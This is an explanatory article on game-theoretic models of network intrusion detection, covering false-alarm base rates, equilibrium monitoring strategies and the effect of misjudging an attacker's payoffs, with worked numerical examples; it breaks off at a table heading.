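# Game-theoretic intrusion detection and the assumption that attacker strategies are known to the defender

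## What is an intrusion detection game?

Game-theoretic intrusion detection is a branch of computer security research that models the detection of break-ins as a mathematical game between a defender and an attacker. The defender chooses how to monitor a network, and the attacker chooses how to attack it with that defence in mind. Researchers solve the game and take the defender's monitoring plan from the solution. The plan depends on what the defender assumes about the attacker, and most models make strong assumptions.

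### What a detector does

An intrusion detection system is software or hardware that monitors computers or a network for signs of malicious activity and raises an alarm when it finds them. Some systems read traffic passing through a gateway, while others run on a single machine and monitor its logs, processes and file changes. Both kinds process a long stream of events, such as connections, logins and log entries, and nearly all of these events are harmless.

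The most familiar method compares events with a list of signatures. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a signature in its glossary as a recognizable pattern associated with an attack, such as a binary string in a virus. Two widely used tools, Snort and Suricata, work this way. The survey *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) reports that one version of Snort had nearly 10,000 signature rules. Signatures detect known attacks accurately but can't detect an attack for which nobody has written a rule.

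An anomaly detector models only normal activity and raises an alarm on large departures from it, so it needs no list of attacks and can catch new ones. It will also raise false alarms, such as when an accountant logs in at midnight to finish the year-end books. A patient intruder can gradually shift the baseline so that illegitimate activity looks normal.

In the third method, engineers collect events, label each one as harmless or as an attack, and use a learning algorithm to fit a rule that separates the two. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) describes such classifiers as central to modern systems, but notes that the labels are expensive and error-prone, especially for emerging threats.

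### Why false alarms dominate

Two numbers describe how well any of these detectors works. The detection rate (true positive rate) is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of harmless events that raise one. Many detectors give each event a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which runs from the corner where the detector never raises an alarm to the corner where it always does. A detector that raises alarms at random would land on the diagonal between them, so a useful one has to stay above it.

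Neither rate tells an operator how far to trust an alarm. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious, and the detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It raises 99 true alarms. It also raises 9,999 false ones, from the 999,900 harmless events, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Bayes' theorem gives the general form:

P(attack, given an alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

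Here p is the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, the term with f dominates. In the example, raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one true alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would remove about 9,000 false ones.

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such numbers, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated the effect of the base rate for a small installation with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching about ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff,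 but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

In *Payoff Based IDS Evaluation*, Collins sets a design rule of one false alarm per eight-hour shift, based on the limit of human patience. A system that makes one judgment a minute makes 480 in a shift, so its false-alarm rate may not exceed about 0.2%.

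Attacks make up a much larger share of events in research datasets. Campos reports that UNSW-NB15, a standard benchmark, has roughly seven harmless events for every attack. At that ratio, about 93% of the alarms from the 99%-and-1% detector in the example would be correct.

### Why researchers turned to games

An ROC curve treats attacks as a fixed collection of samples, but attackers adapt. Axelsson pointed out that a company cannot sell a signature-based product and keep the signatures secret, and that the more capable intruders will vary their techniques to get past them. Collins goes further and treats the detector as a design specification for the attacker, so that if an alarm goes off at 100 connections a minute, a sensible attacker will stay just below that rate.

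The engineers Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar were among the first to model this adaptation mathematically. In 2003 they treated an attacker and a detection system with a network of sensors as the two players of a game, and they extended the approach in 2004 in *A game theoretic analysis of intrusion detection in access control systems*. Lye and Wing had published a game between an attacker and a network administrator in 2002, and *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling* (2003), from Bell Labs, described a game between a network operator and an intruder who picks routes to avoid inspection.

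Alpcan and Başar's later textbook, *Network Security*, gives two main reasons for modeling intrusion detection as a game. First, purely static measures such as classical firewalls cannot stop attackers who change their strategies from day to day. Second, defenders already make strategic decisions constantly about where to use scarce staff and computing power, mostly by rule of thumb, and a model makes those decisions explicit so that others can check them.

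### The vocabulary, in one small game

Hammar (2021) works through a game small enough to solve by hand, with one machine, one vulnerability and one sensor, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Intrusion Detection in Access Control Systems*, a set of lecture slides on the 2004 paper.

The *players* are the decision-makers, here an attacker and a defender. A player's *action set* is the list of moves the model allows. The attacker can attack or hold off. The defender sees whether a sensor has raised an alert, then acts or does nothing. The sensor raises an alert in two-thirds of attacks and in one-third of cases without an attack. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player.

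| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, defender acts | −5 | 5 |
| Attack, defender does nothing | 10 | −15 |
| No attack, defender acts on a false alert | 5 | −10 |
| No attack, defender acts without an alert | 0 | −5 |
| No attack, defender does nothing | 0 | 0 |

A *pure strategy* is a plan with no randomness, such as "act on every alert and otherwise do nothing". A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If the defender acts on every alert, an attack earns 0 on average (two-thirds of −5 plus one-third of 10) and holding off earns 5/3, so the attacker's best response is to hold off. Every alert is then false, so the defender does better to ignore them all. But if the defender ignores them, an attack earns 10, so the attacker attacks and the defender does better to act on alerts again. One player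 can always do better by switching, so no pair of pure strategies is stable.

A *mixed strategy* avoids this by giving each action a probability, so the defender decides at random whether to act on each alert. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. This game has exactly one, in which the attacker attacks with probability 1/5, and the defender acts on 6/7 of alerts (about 86%) and never acts without one.

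The defender's equilibrium frequency of 6/7 comes from the *attacker's* payoffs. If the defender acts on a share q of alerts, the attacker earns 10 − 10q by attacking and 5q/3 by holding off. These are equal only at q = 6/7, where the attacker has no reason to prefer either move. Hammar lists among the model's limitations that its equilibria depend heavily on payoffs that may be unrealistic.

A *minimax strategy* is the defence that minimises the largest expected loss the attacker can cause. With these numbers, the defender acts on 90% of alerts and loses 3 on average whether or not the attack comes. Calculating the 90% requires only the defender's own payoffs and the sensor's error rates. With the Nash equilibrium defence, the defender also loses 3 on average if the attacker behaves as predicted, but about 3.57 if the attacker always attacks. The two defences would be the same in a zero-sum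 game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, but this game is not zero-sum.

A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker observes it and best-responds. Commitment can be worth something. A defender who openly commits to acting on slightly more than 6/7 of alerts makes holding off the attacker's better choice, and the average loss drops from 3 to about 2.86. (That is not the best commitment available in this game, but it shows the mechanism.)

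The last term, *attacker type*, means one of several possible attackers, each with its own payoffs or abilities. The defender assigns a probability to each type. In a game that Liu and colleagues published in 2006, a machine on a wireless network is either malicious or an ordinary user, and its neighbour must decide whether to spend energy monitoring it. Here w is the value of what the neighbour protects, c is the cost of monitoring, and d and f are the detection and false-alarm rates, as before. The payoffs reproduced in a survey by Manshaei and colleagues imply that monitoring a machine that will attack if it is malicious is worthwhile only when the probability of malice exceeds (f·w + c) / ((2d + f)·w). The survey prints a threshold that can never fall below 1, which is evidently an error. With w = 100, c = 5, a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 3.3%.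 Below that, the neighbour does better not to monitor, even though a malicious machine would then attack unobserved.

### What the games are for

Researchers use these games to answer practical questions about running a detector, such as what to monitor and how often. Chen and Leneutre (2009), in *A Game Theoretical Framework on Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks*, consider a network whose machines differ in value. An attacker gains a machine's value if the attack goes undetected and loses the same amount if it is detected. Suppose there are three machines worth 6, 3 and 1, the defender can watch one at a time, and the detector catches half the attacks on the machine it is watching. Ignoring the costs of attacking and monitoring, the defender should watch the first machine two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. The attacker then expects to gain 2 from attacking either.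 The third machine needs no monitoring, since even a certain success there gains only 1. Chen and Leneutre call such targets "self-secured" and advise defenders to ignore them and divide monitoring among the rest so that the attacker expects the same gain from each monitored target.

Other games model the same problem with different equipment. In *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling*, the operator chooses which network links to sample, and how heavily, within a fixed budget. In *A Malware Detector Placement Game for Intrusion Detection* (Schmidt, Alpcan and colleagues, 2007), the choice is where in a network to install the detectors. The defender in Zhu and Başar's 2009 model chooses which sets of signature rules to load, because loading all of them slows the system down.

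Then there is the alarm threshold. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, set thresholds for several machines at once, against an attacker who knows the settings and may target any combination of machines. The defender's loss has two parts:

loss = (damage from the attack) × (probability that every targeted machine's detector misses it) + (cost of investigating false alarms on all machines)

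A more sensitive setting reduces the defender's losses from missed attacks but increases those from false alarms. The best setting for each machine also depends on the others. If each detector independently misses 30% of attacks, an attack on two machines goes undetected only 9% of the time, so adding the second target benefits the attacker only if it more than triples the damage. Tightening the threshold on one machine may also send the attacker to another, so tuning each detector separately works poorly. In numerical tests based on real detection data, the jointly chosen thresholds of Laszka and colleagues gave the defender lower losses than separate tuning or one uniform setting.

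After an alarm, the defender must still decide when to respond, and the base rate matters here too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the fact that few users are hackers, so acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the system pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies to avoid both extremes. Manshaei and colleagues describe 2009 work by Zonouz and colleagues that automates the response itself. This work models the response as a Stackelberg game played over a sequence of system states, in which the defender picks a countermeasure as alerts come in.

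## What do these games assume the defender knows about the attacker?

Most intrusion detection games do not require the defender to know the attacker's strategy beforehand. Critics often object that they do, and that no real defender has this knowledge. In the one-machine game that Hammar works through, the attacker's 1/5 probability of attacking is a result of the calculation. But the calculation uses other information about the attacker, and the 1/5 can only be as accurate as that information.

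### Five kinds of assumption

A model can take up to five things about the attacker as given:

- The action set lists the moves open to the attacker, such as attacking and holding off.
- The payoffs give the value of each outcome to the attacker.
- The rule of choice connects payoffs to moves. It is nearly always best response. (Quantal response, where better options are only more likely, comes up in a later section.)
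- The trace is what the defender's sensors register after each move. In the one-machine game it is an alert after two-thirds of attacks and after one-third of quiet periods.
- The strategy gives the probability of each move.

A model that assumes the attacker's strategy is known doesn't need the attacker's payoffs or a rule for how the attacker chooses, because the defender only needs the best reply to a fixed strategy. An equilibrium model derives the strategy from the other four assumptions.

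For the one-machine game the derivation is short. Let a be the probability of an attack. Acting on an alert improves the defender's result by 20 if the attack is real (5 instead of −15) and worsens it by 10 if it isn't. The defender will act on some alerts and ignore others only if the two effects balance:

a · 2/3 · 20 = (1 − a) · 1/3 · 10

This gives a = 1/5. If the defender loses 15 instead of 10 by acting on a false alert, a rises to 3/11, about 27%, although nothing about the attacker has changed. The attacker's frequency depends on the defender's payoffs, just as the defender's frequency depends on the attacker's payoffs. A model therefore also needs an assumption about what the attacker knows. An attacker who calculates the equilibrium must know the defender's loss from a false alert, and the defender must assume that the attacker knows it.

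### A spammer with fixed habits and a spy who chooses

The objection does hold where a model gives the attacker a fixed distribution of attacks. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) includes both an attacker of that kind and one who chooses what to attack. The network has a file server, which holds sensitive data, and a mail server, which holds little of value. The intruder is a spy with probability p and otherwise a spammer. The defender counts the intruder's hits on the file server over N time slots and classifies the intruder as a spy if the count reaches a threshold T.

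The spammer mostly attacks the mail server and hits the file server now and then, with a distribution that the defender knows. The spy picks a number of hits H, from 0 to N. Each hit earns the spy c_a, and detection costs the spy c_d. The defender's payoff is the reverse of the spy's, apart from a term for false alarms:

spy's payoff = c_a·H − (c_d if H ≥ T)

defender's payoff = −(spy's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · Pr(spammer's hits ≥ T)

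Here c_fa is the cost of mistaking a spammer for a spy, and (1 − p)/p is the number of spammers per spy.

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the defender always used a threshold of 4, the spy would always hit three times. The defender would then do better with a threshold of 3, and the spy would drop to two hits in response. So both randomise, and their probabilities come from the same kind of balancing as before.

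A spy who makes one more hit gains c_a and loses c_d only if the threshold is exactly the new total. The spy is therefore indifferent to the extra hit if the defender picks that threshold with probability c_a/c_d. Since this applies to every total the spy might use, the defender spreads probability evenly over a run of thresholds ending at N. Any leftover probability goes either to the lowest threshold or to N + 1. No intruder can reach N + 1, so under that threshold everyone is classified as a spammer.

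The defender has a similar decision about raising the threshold from T to T + 1. Doing so misses the spies who hit exactly T times and spares the spammers who hit exactly T times. The gain and the loss are equal when:

Pr(spy hits T times) = (c_fa/c_d) · ((1 − p)/p) · Pr(spammer hits T times)

The spy's distribution is therefore a scaled copy of the spammer's. If the probabilities in the full copy would add up to more than 1, the spy drops the lowest numbers of hits, which earn the least. Dritsoula and colleagues call the result a truncated version of the spammer's distribution.

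One of their examples has seven time slots, a 10% chance that a spammer hits the file server in any slot, and four spammers for every spy. A hit is worth 1, detection costs 15 and a false alarm costs 23. The formulas then give these probabilities:

| Hits on the file server | Spammer | Spy | Chance that the defender says "spy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.2% | 8.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 76.1% | 6.7% |
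| 3 | 2.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% |
| 4 or more | 0.3% | 1.7% | 20% to 40% |

The defender uses each threshold from 2 to 7 with probability 1/15 and lets everyone pass the remaining 60% of the time. The spy expects to net 1 from any number of hits between one and seven. For example, a single hit earns 1 at no risk, while seven hits earn 7 but carry a 40% chance of losing 15. This defence catches only about 7% of spies and mislabels about 1.2% of spammers. The detection rate is low because spammers are much more common than spies and the defender loses more from a false alarm than it gains from a detection.

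The defender sometimes uses a threshold of 7, even though the spy almost never hits seven times, because if the threshold never went above 4, a spy who had made four hits would run no extra risk by making three more.

The spy does not always imitate the spammer. In another example, 80% of intruders are spies, and the penalties for detection and false alarms are both 10. The scaled copy of the spammer's distribution then has a total probability of only 1/4, and the spy attacks the file server in every slot with the remaining probability of 3/4. The defender classifies everyone as a spy 30% of the time regardless of what they do, so the spy gains little by attacking less often.

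The model assumes the spammer's strategy and derives the spy's, which copies it. Any error in the spammer's distribution therefore carries over into the prediction of the spy's behaviour. The spy also has to know that distribution to copy it.

### How payoffs shape the detector

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, a later and more general version by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, replaces the spammer with an ordinary user. Both players know the distribution of ordinary behaviour. This fixed distribution is easier to accept, since a defender can measure normal use from logs but has no logs of a spy's future attacks. The paper contrasts its approach with work on media forensics by Stamm and colleagues, who find the defender's best response to a fixed distribution of attacks. It also cites a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues in which each side adapts only once.

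In the general game, the attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour, such as which servers to contact and how often, and the defender may use any rule that classifies each pattern as an attack or not. Six possible patterns allow 64 rules, but the defender loses nothing by considering only seven, each of which flags every pattern whose reward to the attacker exceeds some threshold. If a less rewarding pattern were more likely to raise an alarm than a more rewarding one, the attacker would never use it, and flagging it would produce only false alarms. So in equilibrium the chance of detection never falls as the reward rises, and the defender can produce any detection probabilities that fit this pattern by choosing randomly among the thresholds.

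The attacker's payoffs therefore matter more here than in the one-machine game, where they only determine how often the defender should act on an alert. In this game, the defender cannot draw the line between attack and non-attack without knowing what each pattern is worth to the attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that a standard classifier with a fixed boundary shape, such as logistic regression, will be suboptimal however well it is trained, unless the attacker's rewards happen to have the same shape.

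The payoffs also have to take a particular form. The attacker keeps the reward even if detected but loses a constant amount, and the defender gains that same amount. The paper gives malicious phone apps as an example. By the time an app store removes one, its owner has already made money and loses future income. Spam filtering does not fit, because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing. Tax fraud does not fit either, because the fine usually grows with the amount evaded.

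These restrictions ensure that the equilibrium defence also maximises the defender's worst-case expected payoff. The defender can therefore expect at least that payoff even if the attacker chooses badly or runs an automated script. The Nash equilibrium defence in the one-machine game has no such guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong about how the attacker chooses, but it depends on the model having the right list of attack patterns and the right figure for the harm each one does.

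### What the main models take as given

Two models apply the same ideas to routes through a network. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the defender places sensors along the links between entrances and valuable targets, subject to a budget, a limit on server capacity and a cap on false alarms. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) starts with an attacker who is already inside and moves along an attack graph, a map of the system's vulnerabilities and the steps that lead from one to the next. The defender returns at random times and chooses which nodes to guard.

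The table compares them with the older games. Its row on Bayesian games covers the wireless game by Liu and colleagues and a signalling game by Patcha and Park, both from 2006. In the signalling game, the sender of a message is either an attacker or a regular node.

| Model | Actions | Attacker's payoffs | Rule of choice | Trace | Strategy | What the attacker knows about the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
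| Access-control game (Alpcan and Başar) | Attack or hold off | One number per outcome | Best response | Alert probabilities with and without an attack | Derived | Payoffs and sensor error rates, but not the defender's move |
| Network game (Chen and Leneutre) | How often to attack each target | Value of each target, less the cost of attacking | Best response | One detection rate and one false-alarm rate | Derived | Everything except which target the defender is watching |
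| Intruder classification (Dritsoula and colleagues) | Spy: 0 to N hits | Gain per hit, loss if caught | Best response for the spy, none for the spammer | Exact count of hits | Derived for the spy, given for the spammer | Payoffs and the spammer's distribution, but not the threshold in use |
| Bayesian games with attacker types | Depend on the type | Separate payoffs for each type, and a probability for each type | Best response by each type | Detection and false-alarm rates, or messages | Derived for each type | Payoffs and the defender's initial beliefs, but not the defender's move |
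| Sensor placement (Lin and colleagues) | Routes to one or more targets | Gain if undetected and loss if caught, for each target | Best response | A detection probability for each link | Derived | Three versions: not the placement, the exact placement, or only its probabilities |
| Stealthy intrusion (Kouam and Rass) | Next step on the attack graph | Chance of reaching a target | Best response to the attacker's own beliefs | Certain detection at a guarded node | Derived from those beliefs | Three versions: the exact placement, nothing, or a partial belief |

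None of these models assumes a fixed strategy for a strategic attacker, but they all require the other four inputs, and the amount of information required grows with the size of the system. Hammar also describes a second version of the access-control game, in which attacks vary in intensity. For each kind of attack that occurs, a matrix records how strongly the sensors report every kind. With 20 kinds of attack, the matrix alone has 400 entries. Hammar lists the difficulty of defining all the parameters as a limitation of the first version, and the second does not remove it.

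Chen and Leneutre use fewer numbers. They take the value of each target from the risk assessment an organisation carries out before it installs a detector, and they use the same value for attacker and defender. They also treat the targets as independent, so breaking into one machine doesn't make any other easier to attack. Lin and colleagues let the two sides value a target differently, which is more realistic but requires four numbers per target.

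Chen and Leneutre extend their model to several kinds of attack, each with its own gain, cost and detection rate. In equilibrium, a rational attacker uses only the kinds with the best balance of the three, which are not necessarily those with the largest gain. The defender can predict which kinds the attacker will use only among the attacks the model includes.

Detection rates are hard to measure, and Chen and Leneutre tested what happens when the defender misestimates them. A 25% error in the detection rate changed the players' payoffs by 5% to 11%, and overestimating the rate did more damage than underestimating it. Errors in the false-alarm rate had little effect. This makes sense when monitoring capacity is scarce, because the defender then divides it according to the attacker's gain from each target, and false alarms don't affect that gain.

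The other assumptions about traces are stronger. Kouam and Rass assume that every sensor has a 100% detection rate, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice. Lin and colleagues allow imperfect sensors but assume that, once placed, each one succeeds or fails independently. Under that assumption, an attacker who passes two sensors that each catch half of intruders escapes 25% of the time. The attacker would escape 50% of the time if every disguise that fooled one sensor also fooled the other.

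A best response can also be hard for the attacker to compute. Lin and colleagues show that an attacker who sees the exact placement of sensors can find the best route by solving a shortest-path problem, which a computer does quickly. They prove that finding the best response is NP-hard when the attacker knows only the probabilities of different placements, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A real attacker might therefore settle for a good route instead of the best one.

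Dritsoula and colleagues cite studies of professional athletes, whose choices match the predicted frequencies, as evidence that people can play mixed equilibria. They suggest that players learn how often their opponents make each move, without calculating anything. That seems plausible for athletes who meet the same situation hundreds of times, but an intruder who gets one attempt at a network has no such practice.

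The simulations in these papers assume a rule for how the attacker chooses a strategy, so they don't test that rule. Chen and Leneutre's equilibrium defence did better than 300 random ones, but the simulated attacker always chose the best response. In Kouam and Rass's experiments, each simulated attacker also follows the best route given what it believes.

In Bayesian games the defender does not need to know which type of attacker it faces, but does need the full list of types, with payoffs and a starting probability for each. In Patcha and Park's game the defender then revises these probabilities as messages arrive. Having several types also makes the mathematics harder. Dritsoula and colleagues solve their game by reducing it to a single payoff matrix, and they note that this reduction would not work with two or more kinds of strategic attacker.

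### What the attacker knows about the defence

Lin and colleagues give a small example in which the defender does better by hiding its sensor's location. Two separate routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one sensor, which detects every attack on the route where it is placed. Each undetected attack gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, while each detected attack gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. If the attacker can see the sensor, it attacks only by the other route, and the defender ends up with −1. If the defender places the sensor by coin toss and the attacker knows the odds but not the result, each route is worth 1 to the attacker on average, so it attacks by both. The sensor then catches one of the two attacks, and the defender ends up with 0.

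Kouam and Rass exclude randomised defences, which they consider often difficult to run in practice, and instead vary what the attacker knows. In their Stackelberg version, the attacker sees exactly which nodes have a guard, while in the "blind" version the attacker doesn't know where the guards are and treats every node as equally likely to have one.

The blind version comes close to what the original objection describes. The attacker's beliefs are fixed, so the attacker's route is too. The defender can calculate that route and look for the placement that best blocks it. In effect, the defender knows the attacker's strategy, although the model derives it from an assumption about the attacker's beliefs. An attacker who guessed how the defender was reasoning would take a different route.

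In the third version, the attacker has partial beliefs, which the defender shapes by planting misleading signs. Suppose that an attacker can reach a target by two short routes, through node B or node C, and succeeds 80% of the time on a route with no guard. The defender can guard one node. An informed attacker avoids the guard and succeeds 80% of the time wherever it is. But if planted evidence makes C look slightly more dangerous, the attacker goes through B, and a defender who guards B stops the attack every time. (The paper's own worked example sends the attacker down the route that looks more dangerous, evidently a slip. Swapping the two nodes leaves the result the same.)

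Kouam and Rass prove that, under the best placement against such beliefs, the attacker's average success rate is no higher than an informed attacker's under the Stackelberg placement. The proof assumes that the attacker's beliefs follow the distribution the defender meant to create, so the guarantee no longer applies if the attacker recognizes the deception.

How much these differences matter depends on the network. Kouam and Rass tried all three versions on an attack graph for the MiR100, a mobile robot that moves goods inside factories and warehouses. The best placement was the same each time, because many entry points have only one feasible route to a given target, so knowing the defence cannot change the attacker's path. With five guarded nodes, the attacker succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest paths. The three versions gave different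 placements on their graph of Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application with four largely separate lines of attack. There, using the Stackelberg placement against attackers with partial beliefs made the defence worse.

An attacker may also not know what the defender measures. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a defender who at first only counts visits to a valuable server, and later also records how many of a user's connection attempts fail. Port scanners, which probe a network for openings, tend to have many failed attempts. The new measurement clearly improved the defender's payoff while the attacker didn't know about it. Once the attacker knew, most of the improvement disappeared, though the defender still did better than with visits alone. They advise defenders to consider this before paying for new data, since the most successful measurement is one the attacker has not discovered.

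## What happens when the defender is wrong about the attacker's payoffs or actions?

A wrong guess about the attacker can leave the defender's expected loss unchanged or multiply it many times. In a zero-sum game, where the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, a minimax defence caps the expected loss whatever the attacker does, provided the model includes every available action and values the losses correctly. In other games the equilibrium defence often has no such cap, and a small error about the attacker's payoffs can lead the attacker to attack constantly instead of occasionally.

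Wan, Cho and colleagues, in *Foureye*, use the term *hypergame* for a conflict in which the two sides see different games. A hypergame includes the true game, the game the attacker perceives and the game the defender perceives. Conventional game theory covers the case where all three are the same. A player may misjudge the other's preferences or overlook some of the other's moves. For example, a defender who expects only outsiders scanning the network won't plant fake keys, a trap that works mainly against insiders.

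### The zero-sum guarantee

The earlier game with three machines, worth 6, 3 and 1, shows how the guarantee works if the defender's loss is always the attacker's gain. The defender watches the first machine two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, so the expected loss is 2 if the attacker targets either of these and 1 if the attacker targets the third.

If an attacker mixes the three targets, the defender's expected loss per attack is an average of these numbers, so it can't exceed the largest, which is 2. No other defence has a lower worst case, so 2 is called the *value* of the game. The defender doesn't have to predict which machine the attacker will choose, because an attacker who picks targets at random, or who has a grudge against the third machine's owner, does no more damage on average than the one in the model.

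Lin and colleagues give the general calculation as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. In a zero-sum game it amounts to this:

make v as small as possible, subject to: expected loss from action a ≤ v, for every listed action a

The defender chooses the probabilities of the different defences, and v is the cap on the defender's average loss. The calculation uses only the defender's own losses, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's motives. Individual losses can still be higher than v. An attack on the first machine goes undetected two times in three, and the defender then loses 6.

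### Unlisted actions and wrong losses

The program has one constraint for each listed action, so nothing limits the loss from an action that is missing from the list. Suppose the network contains a forgotten test server worth 5. The defender never watches it, so an attack on it causes a loss of 5 instead of at most 2. If the defender had known about the server, the best defence would have been to watch it about 43% of the time and the other three machines about 52%, 5% and 0% of the time, for an expected loss of at most 2.86.

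Misjudging the losses does similar damage. If the second machine is really worth 9, the original defence loses 6 when the attacker chooses that machine, while a defender who knew the right figure could have kept the loss to 3.6.

In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) found both a guarantee and a way around it in a system that the US Army Research Laboratory was considering using. The system decides when to call in extra analysts to inspect security alerts. About 1,919 alerts arrive in a normal hour and the regular staff can inspect 1,920, so there is almost no slack. The defender can make 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks. The attacker sends extra alerts to build up a backlog, and an average wait of more than four hours is unacceptable.

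Earlier researchers had trained the defence by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, against an attacker who behaved at random. Shah and colleagues then trained an attacker to beat it. When this attacker had as many extra alerts as the defender had extra inspections, the wait never exceeded three hours and stayed under two hours 97% of the time. To explain the result, they modelled the contest as a zero-sum game and showed that some defence achieves the game's value against every attacker strategy in the model.

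How good that value is depends on the two budgets. When the attacker's budget is no larger than the defender's, even the simple rule of calling in enough help to remove any backlog above a set limit provably gives a reasonable guarantee. But if the attacker has over 4,800 more alerts than the defender has inspections, no defence can be expected to prevent a severe backlog. In the simulations, an attacker with a budget only 10% larger than the defender's kept the wait above four hours 22% of the time.

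The attacker got around the guarantee by changing the size of its batches. An extra analyst must stay at least 15 minutes, so the defender can add inspections only in blocks of 60. The original model also made the attacker send alerts in multiples of 60, although a real attacker has no reason to. When Shah and colleagues allowed multiples of 30, the attacker used small numbers of alerts to provoke disproportionately large responses until the defender had no more resources to add, and the wait was unacceptable 12% of the time.

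Adding the new attack to the defence's training repaired it. The retrained version allowed a somewhat larger backlog before requesting help, and the wait stayed under two hours 95% of the time. It also withstood smaller batches, down to a single alert. But the repair was possible only because somebody had thought to question the batch size, and the attacker in these tests could still only send alerts.

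Sometimes a defender knows that an action exists but leaves it out because the full list is too long. Lin and colleagues face this problem with routes through a network. One shortcut is to list only the routes that are best for the attacker against some particular placement of sensors. When the attacker doesn't know the placement, this missed the best route in 46% of their comparisons, because a route that is second-best against every placement can be the best on average. A wider search found the best route 99% of the time. With that search, the defender's Stackelberg payoffs differed from those in the fully listed games by 0.43% of the payoff range on average and 4.3% at most.

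These networks were small, and the researchers could check every route. They also note that in a Stackelberg game, omitting attacker actions can make the defender's prospects look better or worse than they are. They can look worse because the attacker may have preferred a missing action to a more harmful one. In a zero-sum game, the omission can only make the defender's prospects look better.

### When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

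Researchers often set the attacker's gain equal to the defender's loss to make a game easier to solve. Dritsoula and colleagues do this for the reward from an attack, as does *Security Attacks on Smart Grid Scheduling and Their Defences* (2018). Even then, the whole game is usually not zero-sum, because the expense of monitoring lowers the defender's payoff without raising the attacker's.

Lin and colleagues show that if the defender's payoff in every outcome is a fixed negative multiple of the attacker's, the Nash and Stackelberg defences give the defender the same payoff, as they do in a zero-sum game. This is because whenever the attacker is indifferent between two actions, the defender is indifferent to which one the attacker takes. Without that property, two actions that are nearly equal for the attacker may have very different payoffs for the defender.

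A simple monitoring game shows how much this can matter. It belongs to a family that Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey in *Inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who may be breaking rules and hiding it. In each period the attacker either attacks or holds off, and the defender either monitors or doesn't. An undetected attack gains the attacker g, and a detected one costs the attacker p. Holding off is worth 0. Monitoring catches an attack with probability d, so if the defender monitors a share m of the time, the detection rate is m·d. An attack then earns, on average:

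(1 − m·d)·g − m·d·p

This is zero, and the attacker is indifferent, when:

m·d = g/(g + p)

Suppose g = 2, p = 8 and d = 0.8. The right-hand side is 2/10, so the defender has to catch 20% of attacks, which means monitoring 25% of the time.

The attack rate comes from the defender's side. Let monitoring cost 1 per period and each missed attack cost 25. If the attacker attacks in a share a of periods, monitoring saves 0.8 × 25 × a = 20a on average, so it just pays for itself when a = 5%. In equilibrium the defender's expected loss per period is:

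0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 25 = 1.25

The first term is the monitoring bill and the second is the damage from missed attacks, which occur in 4% of periods.

Now suppose the defender has misjudged the attacker and g is really 4. The defender still monitors 25% of the time and catches 20% of attacks. But an attack earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 on average, so an attacker who knows the monitoring rate attacks in every period. Undetected attacks rise from 4% to 80% of periods, and the defender's loss rises from 1.25 to 0.25 + 0.8 × 25 = 20.25.

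A small underestimate of the attacker's gain g is enough to make attacking worthwhile. The equilibrium defence monitors just enough to make the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so if g is slightly above 2, the attacker does better on average by attacking. Overestimating the penalty p has the same effect, because only the ratio of g to p matters. An attacker who gains 2 and risks 4 is as hard to deter as one who gains 4 and risks 8.

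The whole increase in loss to 20.25 comes from the defender's mistake about g, not from the larger gain itself. A defender who knew that g was 4 would monitor about 42% of the time and catch a third of attacks. The equilibrium attack rate would still be 5%, because it depends only on the defender's costs. The loss would still be 1.25, because missing fewer attacks would exactly offset the extra cost of monitoring.

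### Too much monitoring is the cheaper mistake

The table gives the defender's expected loss per period for three monitoring rates. Where the attacker is indifferent, it uses the equilibrium attack rate of 5%.

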